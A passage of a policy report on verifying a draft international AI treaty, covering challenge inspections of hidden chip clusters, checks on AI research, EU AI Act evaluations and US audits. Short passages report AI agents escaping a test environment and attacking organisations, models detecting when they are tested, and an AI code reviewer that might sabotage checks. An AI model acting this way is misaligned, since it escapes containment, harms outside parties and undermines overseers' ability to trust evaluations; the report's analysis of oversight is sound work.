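Parshall's method also needs electricity data that inspectors can trust. Trusting the data is reasonable when a government is looking for a company that breaks the law. When the government is the suspect, it may own the utility and can alter the records. Even accurate records raise privacy concerns. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of heavy electricity users to help them find cannabis growers, and a civil liberties group sued. Parshall expects fewer legal obstacles in the United States if investigators look only at commercial customers.

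### What Article X provides

Article X of the draft treaty would let any member request a challenge inspection based on "credible information" about dangerous AI activities. The request would go to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The council could also propose an inspection itself, using information that governments and whistleblowers sent to the treaty's technical staff.

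| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Goes ahead unless 31 of 41 council members object | Every council member must agree |
| Deadline for the decision | 12 hours | None |
| Inspected state's role in the decision | None | Full vote if it is on the council |
| Access | Up to five days after the state learns the location | 24 hours after the council's decision |
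| Searching people who leave | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Inspectors | OPCW staff, excluding nationals of the two states | Individuals whom both states have approved |
| Time on site | Up to 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more | Not specified |
| Yearly limit | None | 20 in each state |

The draft is stricter than the chemical treaty once the council has agreed to an inspection. Inspectors would get in much sooner, and officials could search people as well as vehicles at the exits. But the draft is much weaker at the decision stage, because the council's agreement is hard to get, whereas an inspection requested under the chemical treaty is hard to block.

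The rule on inspectors could also cause delay. The technical staff would help states keep lists of approved inspectors, which should prevent arguments after an inspection is requested, but the draft doesn't say whether a state could withdraw its approval of an inspector after learning which site is under suspicion. The chemical treaty forbids such withdrawals, and an AI treaty would need the same rule.

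The limit of 20 challenge inspections a year would be adequate for large sites. Parshall estimates that about fifty American industrial sites use enough power to hide a cluster of 20,000 H100s, so inspectors could visit all of them in two and a half years. The limit would be far too low to find small clusters by random search. With 130 clusters hidden among 235,000 sites, 20 random visits a year for two years would have about a 2% chance of finding one. Inspectors would therefore need good evidence for each challenge inspection, or a separate programme of random visits that did not count towards the limit.

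### A veto for the suspect

If the United States suspected a warehouse near Chengdu and asked for an inspection, China could veto the request because it sits on the council. The United States could likewise block an inspection in Texas, and either country could block an inspection of an ally. Adding members would make requests harder to approve, because each member would have its own veto. If each member independently agreed to 80% of requests, a council of two would approve 64% of them and a council of five only 33%.

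China would also learn about the request before deciding on it. Article X lets officials watch the exits during the 24 hours after the council calls for an inspection, but the council has no deadline for making that call. China could therefore spend two weeks asking for more information, empty the warehouse, and then agree. Under the chemical treaty, an accuser can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors arrive. The draft has no such rule, and a council that has to weigh the evidence would probably want to know which building it concerns.

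Scher and colleagues defend the council's structure on the grounds that no agreement can work without both the United States and China, and that neither is likely to accept one it can't control. The two countries also have reasons to use their vetoes sparingly. If China refused an American request, it could expect the United States to refuse its next one, and its own refusal would look suspicious. This reciprocity could work while relations are good, but a government with something to hide would probably put up with the suspicion.

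A refusal could also make the dispute more dangerous. Although the United States would need China's consent to inspect the warehouse, it could bomb the building without that consent if it had credible evidence of a serious violation. Article XII of the draft allows "Protective Actions" in such cases, including cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. These are a last resort and should normally follow measures such as sanctions. The council reviews them only afterwards.

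New START avoided this problem by allowing each side 18 inspections a year without evidence or the other's approval. The AI draft protects the inspected state with both a quota and a veto, although a quota alone would prevent endless harassment. If the United States and China could each use their share of the 20 inspections without a vote, they would not need to make formal accusations and could not block visits. Both would lose some control, but they would know in advance how many visits to expect.

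### Would inspectors arrive in time?

Even if the council agreed immediately, a large cluster could finish a banned run before inspectors got in. The table below assumes that the council calls for an inspection the moment the run starts. The last column adds the five days that Article XI allows the suspected state to answer questions. Article X doesn't require the accuser to ask questions first.

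| H100s | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP | Share complete after 24 hours | Share complete after six days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | Under 1% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 9% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 86% | Finished |
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Finished | Finished |

These times use the draft's assumption about chip speed. Inspectors would have less time than the table shows, because nobody would notice the run the moment it began. If the run used 10,000 chips, they would have little more than a day to detect it, persuade the council and reach the building.

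A higher limit would give inspectors more time. For a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, each run would take a hundred times as long, so 100,000 chips would need 12 days and 10,000 would need 117. Six days of questions and travel would take only 5% of the longer run.

The draft also lets inspectors act before training starts, because any undeclared cluster with more than 16 H100s is a violation, whatever its owner does with it. Constructing a building for 10,000 chips and connecting it to the grid takes far longer than the 28-hour training run, so governments would have more time to notice the construction. They should request an inspection as soon as they have good evidence of hidden chips, without waiting for signs of training. This would work less well if the operator installed the chips in an existing factory, where there might be little construction to see.

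### What would be left to find

If inspectors arrived after the run had finished, the chips might still be there, because removing them takes time. If ten crews each took 15 minutes to disconnect an eight-chip server and load it onto a lorry, they could remove 1,000 chips in about three hours and 10,000 in about 31 hours. An operator could therefore remove a medium-sized cluster within the 24 hours' notice unless officials were already watching the exits. The operator of a larger one would need more crews or a head start.

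An empty hall would still contain heavy power cables and cooling equipment that a normal warehouse doesn't need. The utility's records could show months of steady demand followed by a sudden drop. If the suspected government owned the utility, inspectors could check its records against satellite heat images that the accuser already had. These signs would be good evidence that the hall had been a data centre, but they wouldn't show what it had computed.

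The computers' own logs would be more informative, but an operator could delete or falsify them within minutes. Inspectors might recover some files from storage drives if the drives were still there. Evidence from staff would be harder to destroy. Technicians would remember installing the machines, and researchers would know what they had trained, although both might be afraid to talk in front of officials from the government that employed them. Interviews abroad with people who had already left could be more productive.

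The trained model is the easiest thing to remove. Sending a one-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 13 minutes. Article X lets officials check people and vehicles at the exits, but it does not cover data cables. The draft could easily be amended to require cutting the connection when the notice arrives, though the operator might already have copied the model elsewhere.

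Finding the site would still be worthwhile. The council could require the state to give up the chips, which would prevent another run there. Anyone using the copied model on a large scale would also need other chips, and under a working treaty most of those would be in declared data centres. A challenge inspection can therefore limit the damage from a finished run, but it can't undo the run the way destroying a stock of nerve agent removes the weapon.

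### Letting anomalies trigger inspections

Because governments are reluctant to accuse one another, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that certain anomalies in monitoring data should automatically trigger a challenge inspection. An international network would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with voluntary reports from operators. Inspectors could also make routine visits to the largest sites and respond to requests from governments.

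The argument for an automatic trigger is that states don't request challenge inspections when the violator has a powerful ally. This only partly explains the chemical cases, but the trigger would also help with several of the other reasons, because no government would have to make the accusation, reveal a source or risk being the first to use the procedure.

The main technical difficulty is false alarms, and Parshall's data show how uncertain their number is. One plausible trigger for an inspection would be almost constant electricity demand averaging more than 50 kW. The United States has about 492,000 commercial buildings that average above 50 kW. In a sample of metered buildings, 0.8% had demand that steady, which would mean about 3,700 false alarms nationwide. A computer model designed to represent all American buildings gave about eight. The metered sample was not representative, but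 the model may miss unusual buildings. With a limit of 20 inspections a year, inspectors could visit eight buildings within a year but would need 185 years to visit 3,700.

A cheat could also trigger false alarms on purpose by running legal equipment around the clock in several harmless buildings. This could use up the year's inspections before the prohibited work began elsewhere. Exempting automatic inspections from the annual limit would prevent this, but governments would then have to accept an unknown number of visits.

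*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites the Soviet objections to on-site inspection and recommends inspecting only the largest AI clusters. Limiting the trigger to clusters above 10 MW would produce fewer alarms, but it would miss the small sites that are hardest to find by other means. The suspected state might also control the electricity data that set off the alarm. If it refused entry, inspectors would be in the same position as the IAEA in Iran.

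Automatic triggers would be easier to accept if the first step were mild. An unusual power reading could start the five-day period for questions, with a visit only if the reading remained unexplained. An alarm with few innocent explanations, such as a registered chip responding from an undeclared address, could lead straight to a visit. The IAEA similarly asks a state about an inconsistency before requesting complementary access. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave open how sensitive the triggers should be, and it would be sensible to test them on real grid data before negotiating the number of inspections.

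### Who would do the inspecting

Andersson Sundén and colleagues base their proposal on Uppsala University's database of 99 verification arrangements. The parties to two-state treaties nearly always inspected each other. In treaties with more members, an international institution provided the inspectors 47% of the time, and institutional inspectors were eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring. The researchers conclude that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate, similar to the OPCW.

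The database records what states agreed to, not whether it worked. But the reasons for using an institution are persuasive. Dozens of states can't easily arrange to inspect one another, and a government would find it harder to dismiss a neutral inspector's findings as politically motivated. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would be open to all countries and have its own technical staff, but the United States and China would also run separate verification programmes and receive everything the staff learned. The two countries would probably demand this, though smaller members might then doubt the staff's neutrality.

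Recruiting inspectors would be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of OPCW and IAEA inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. At $500,000 each, 100 engineers would cost $50 million a year, about half the OPCW's budget. A limit on length of service, like the OPCW's seven years, would make recruitment harder.

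Not every inspector would need to be a leading AI researcher. Someone who has run data centres could recognise AI chips, check serial numbers and notice that a cooling system was too large for the declared equipment. A smaller group of specialists would be needed to examine training code and logs. Governments or universities could lend some of these specialists for a year or two, which would also keep the specialists' knowledge current in a field where Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. But borrowed experts might return to a competitor of the company they had inspected, and under Article X the suspected state could refuse to approve them.

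## Inspecting AI research organisations

A limit on training runs controls how much computation a developer uses, but not how efficiently. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two thirds each year. If that continued for three years, a run within the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that would have taken 27 times as much computation at the start.

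The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore also restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. Officials would either prohibit a line of restricted research or class it as "controlled", which would let researchers continue under monitoring. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

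Research is much harder to inspect than hardware because ideas leave little physical trace. A new training method may consist of a few lines of code, and an inspector who finds them must still work out what they are for.

### How little hardware a new idea needs

Barnett examined 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. For each innovation, Barnett estimated how much computation the original experiments used and how powerful the hardware was. About half of the innovations would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100 chips.

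One of the 36 was the transformer, the design that most large language models use. Its inventors used eight older chips with less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100. By Barnett's estimate, all their experiments took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could now perform in about 28 hours.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites the finding about eight H100s and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. The draft treaty, which Scher co-wrote, lets people keep up to 16 H100s without registering them, so a violator could do a good deal of prohibited research on legal hardware.

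The main reply is that showing that an idea works takes far more computing power than coming up with it. Developers report that many methods do well in small experiments but disappoint in large ones. Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at scale. The hardware capacity used for a typical innovation has also roughly doubled every year, and if that continues, it will reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028. However, researchers with few chips would probably use them more carefully and look for methods that need less computation.

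Anyone who wants to use a new idea in a large model would need a large cluster, and most large clusters would be under inspection. Scher suggests that inspectors review the code for training runs on declared clusters and look for unfamiliar methods. A secret group could then discover something on eight chips but would risk exposure when it tried to use the discovery on 10,000 chips. This check fails if the group also has a large secret data centre.

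### How older treaties treat laboratories

The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't require governments to declare laboratories that make less than 100 g of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals, although 100 g of nerve agent contains many lethal doses. Above that amount, the government must approve the laboratory, which may make no more than 10 kg a year. The government must tell the OPCW about a new laboratory at least 180 days before it starts work. At least 90 days before each year begins, it must also report what the laboratory expects to make and why. Inspectors can then compare the plan with the chemicals and records they find.

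The negotiators could accept this exemption because an army needs tonnes of a chemical weapon, and a laboratory making 99 g a year will never produce that much. A similar exemption for small AI laboratories would be riskier, because an idea discovered using eight chips is easy to copy, and its owner can use it in a data centre of any size.

The IAEA's Additional Protocol covers research even when it involves no nuclear material. A state must declare the location and general nature of any work to develop nuclear fuel technology that its government funds, authorises or controls. Testing the bearings of an empty centrifuge at a state laboratory, for example, is declarable. For research without government involvement, the state need only make every reasonable effort to report work on the most sensitive subjects, such as enrichment and reprocessing. Theoretical and basic scientific research is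 exempt.

The agency learns from these declarations who has the relevant skills and where they work. If inspectors later find a centrifuge project that the state should have declared, they don't have to prove that it was meant for a bomb, because hiding it was already a breach. A register of AI research organisations could work the same way. However, both nuclear exceptions would cause problems, because private companies do most frontier AI research and turning a theoretical idea into a working program may take an afternoon.

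### Sorting the possible checks

Scher lists 28 ways to verify or support limits on research and groups them by target. The table sorts them by what would prompt their use.

| When used | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Routinely, at research organisations and chip companies (11) | Resident auditors; AI-assisted code review; registered research plans; review before publication; records available on request; signed staff attestations; monitoring software on work devices; secure workplaces; tests for unexplained gains in a model's abilities; checks on chip design tools; checks on chip factories |
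| Routinely, at declared data centres (5) | Checks on training methods, training data, experiments, and what people ask models to do; limits on which models the chips may run |
| On suspicion (4) | Interviews; international search warrants; lie detection; sting operations |
| To find grounds for suspicion (3) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known targets; intelligence to find unknown ones |
| To prevent violations (5) | Orders from national leaders to comply; education for researchers; limits on developing AI that can do AI research; limits on spreading it; protection of existing algorithms and data |

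Some of these fit more than one row. For example, inspectors could routinely interview every researcher once a year, or interview only those they suspected.

Several of the routine measures are cheap, including staff attestations, in which five or more employees from different divisions would sign a statement that their organisation was doing no prohibited research. American law already requires chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports, with criminal penalties for lying. Scher expects attestations to fail against a highly competent violator, which could choose signatories who knew nothing about the prohibited research.

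Registered research plans resemble the chemical laboratory's yearly forecast. Hospitals already submit drug trials for review before starting them, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares approval of large training runs with approval of dangerous biological experiments. Registration would mainly stop researchers from breaking the rules by accident. A researcher who avoided registering would also find it harder to claim they had made an honest mistake. But reviewers would often have to guess where a project might lead.

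Testing models for unexplained gains is the closest of these measures to nuclear material accounting. If a company's new model is much better than its declared computation, data and methods would explain, somebody may have done undeclared research. The comparison is much less exact than a plutonium balance, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities from these inputs. Some models can also detect when they are being tested. A surprising score would therefore justify questions but wouldn't prove a violation.

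### Resident auditors and code review

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would supply full-time auditors to selected organisations, including former AI developers and projects whose permitted work is hard to distinguish from prohibited research. American nuclear power stations have had resident inspectors of this kind since 1978. An auditor who is in the office every day learns who works on what, and can ask why three senior researchers have stopped coming to meetings, a change that someone who visits once a year would probably miss.

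Unlike a nuclear reactor, which stays in one building, a researcher can work at home on a private laptop and rent chips abroad. Scher proposes monitoring software on work devices and, if that isn't enough, secure offices where staff may not bring their own phones, but neither measure would stop someone from working on a second computer at night.

Inspectors could instead ask a company to keep records of meetings, code changes and chip use, and to hand over the records the inspectors select, so that a rival government's auditors don't overhear the company's methods. This would expose fewer secrets, but inspectors would learn only what the staff had written down.

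With AI-assisted code review, an AI system would read all the organisation's code and report only possible violations, such as a new training algorithm. Companies already use similar tools to find bugs and security holes. Even a poor reviewer might catch a long project. If it recognised only one prohibited change in ten, and the project needed 50 such changes, its chance of missing them all would be:

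0.9⁵⁰ = about 0.5%

This assumes that the reviewer has an independent chance of noticing each change. If the researchers had their own copy of the reviewer, they could rewrite every change until it passed, and the real review would miss all 50. Inspectors would also need to know that they had received all the code, and to trust the reviewing AI, which a clever user might trick or which might itself try to sabotage the checks.

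### Interviews and search warrants

Interviews have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors question a plant's staff. The number of people to question in AI is manageable, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. If each team of inspectors held two interviews a day for 220 days a year, about a dozen teams could interview them all annually. Interviewing the estimated 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences would take about 160 teams. The most important group may be much smaller. In 2025 David Luan, who ran Amazon's laboratory for advanced AI, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget for building a frontier model.

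Getting honest answers would be harder. The draft treaty would let American and Chinese officials conduct the interviews, and the researcher's own government could supervise to prevent misconduct. If that government was running a secret project, the researcher would have to confess in front of its officials. Lie detectors offer little help because scientists have not established that polygraph tests are reliable for screening, although the CIA and the National Security Agency require them for all their staff.

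Inspectors could still learn something by separately asking ten colleagues what their team did last spring and comparing the answers. They could also check the answers against employment records, since the draft suggests tracking where former AI researchers work. A well-known researcher who leaves a company and has no visible new job would be worth asking about. The International Science and Technology Center, which opened in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful, paid work, is a gentler precedent for this kind of tracking.

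An international search warrant would let inspectors search a suspect's property, files and computers. Research is difficult to do without notes, so a search might find written records. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve each warrant. Scher cites the chemical challenge inspection as a precedent for short-notice searches.

A warrant system would have one advantage over that model. A judge would assess the evidence, so the decision to search would look less like one government accusing another. But somebody would still have to supply the evidence, which could expose an intelligence source. The inspectors would probably also need the local police to get them into the building, and a guilty government could use the delay to warn the suspect, who could then delete the files before the search began.

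As a routine measure, organisations could protect some of this evidence by regularly filing a cryptographically signed record of their code for later audit, much as nuclear fuel factories file daily reports. This would not cover secret laboratories, which would not file records.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against secret laboratories. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties their information helps it collect, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI inspectorate could offer similar rewards.

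Making the research a crime would also discourage most people from doing it. Scher informally guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If the starting point is the 5,000 technical staff at leading companies, that leaves the equivalent of 50 to 500 people. They might achieve little if they were scattered around the world, but a government that gathered 200 of them in one place would have as many people as the DeepSeek-V3 paper has authors.

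### When AI systems do the research

Most of these methods for finding secret projects depend on people, who can be interviewed, followed or persuaded to talk. Scher expects AI systems to do much of the research, perhaps all, by the time any treaty takes effect. A secret project would then need fewer people, so it would have fewer potential whistleblowers. Suppose each person has a 2% chance of reporting the project in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it is 64% with 50 people and 10% with five.

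Computing power would become the only scarce input, so secret data centres would be the most serious problem for research limits too. A cluster that runs a capable model can be much smaller, and therefore harder to find, than one that trains it. An operator could also copy the model to as many sites as the available chips could support.

Inspection might become easier in declared data centres. An AI system that does research has to write out its code and often its reasoning, and software could screen all of it for prohibited work. AI companies already screen conversations for other kinds of misuse, such as attempts to make biological weapons. People would also object less to constant surveillance of a program than of a scientist. But users can disguise a request, for instance by splitting a prohibited experiment into harmless-looking pieces. The company would also have to prove to outsiders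 that it screened everything.

A stricter rule would allow chips to run only approved models that can't do advanced AI research. Scher compares this with the digital locks that film and music companies use to prevent copying, which have a poor record. Testers also can't yet establish the upper limit of a model's abilities. They might approve a model as harmless and later learn that it could do prohibited research with better instructions or a little extra training.

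### What the EU and the United States can do now

No government has the power to verify an international limit on AI research, but the European Commission already has strong powers over companies that offer AI models in the EU. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the information it has requested is not enough to show whether the company complies with the Act (European Commission, *Article 92*). It may also evaluate a model to investigate serious risks across the EU, especially after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

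The first power closely resembles an IAEA special inspection, which is also triggered by inadequate information. The second is also an inspection on suspicion, usually triggered by the scientists' alert. In both cases the inspecting body itself decides to act, unlike in a chemical challenge inspection.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to request a model's source code, its weights and access to the computers that host it, up to everything the company's own employees can see. The rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may appoint outside experts after checking, among other things, whether they have had contracts with any AI provider in the previous 12 months. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal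 proceedings. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a company that doesn't properly supply requested information.

The Commission may also order a company to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. This stops the company from learning which tests they used and preparing for them next time, but it also removes a record that could show whether an evaluator had copied the model's weights. Chemical inspectors don't have this privacy, because escorts from the host government go with them. Before the rules were finalised, the industry association CCIA Europe (2026) asked for stronger protection of models' security and of companies' rights of defence. The final rules require outside experts to follow security protocols and give companies at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings.

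OpenAI and Anthropic may provide the first major test. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's AI got out of a test environment and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies questions in October. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

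These investigations would also be inspections on suspicion, and like chemical clarification requests, they start with questions. But the AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the companies might still have failed to assess the risks properly. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases. If the exemption covers internal testing, the EU's powers would be weakest where inspectors would have to verify limits on research.

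The American arrangement looks more like routine inspection, but without an independent inspectorate. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company has since agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December, though no deadline has been stated for finishing the audits. The companies also aim for an independent committee of each board to review compliance by the end of January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

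The audits will not depend on suspicion, and over time auditors could learn what normal work at a company looks like. But each company hires its own auditor, whereas the draft treaty's auditors would come from governments. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". The audits could still be useful practice for a treaty, because companies would have to work out what an outsider needs to see.

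### Free inquiry, privacy and political abuse

Scientists might reasonably fear that a ban on dangerous research would spread to harmless work. The United States has tried such controls before. Its law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case once it became moot, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates free speech. Until 1996 the United States also controlled many kinds of encryption as if they were weapons.

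At the Asilomar conference of 1975, biologists agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with DNA. Supporters of limits on research can cite this as evidence that scientists will sometimes accept restrictions, but the biologists wrote those rules themselves and the rules were voluntary. The draft treaty would use criminal law. Its technical body could later widen the list of restricted subjects, and the treaty already leaves room to add research on brain-inspired AI. A narrow list with an expiry date for each entry would be easier to defend, because officials would have to justify each restriction again to renew it. Even a narrow list would delay some benefits of AI along with the dangers, as Barnett acknowledges.

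The privacy objection is strongest against monitoring software, lie detectors and intelligence agents who question a researcher's friends. Scher replies that software could do most of the monitoring and pass only possible violations to a person, and that many employers already monitor work computers. People with secret government jobs accept even closer surveillance. But they knew the conditions when they took those jobs, whereas a new treaty might impose surveillance on a university researcher already working in the field. Inspectors could reduce the intrusion by monitoring organisations and their chips first, and individuals only when there was specific evidence against them.

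Political abuse is harder to prevent. A government could label a critic a high-risk researcher, then cite the treaty to justify reading the critic's messages or searching their home. Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse some of the 28 mechanisms for repression, and considers whistleblower channels among the safest. An international judge could block an improper search by foreign inspectors, but would offer little protection against the researcher's own police. The draft treaty requires every member to create or empower an agency that keeps in touch with researchers and punishes violations, and it leaves the penalties to national law. In a country without independent courts, that agency could use the treaty to justify repression that the government might have wanted anyway.
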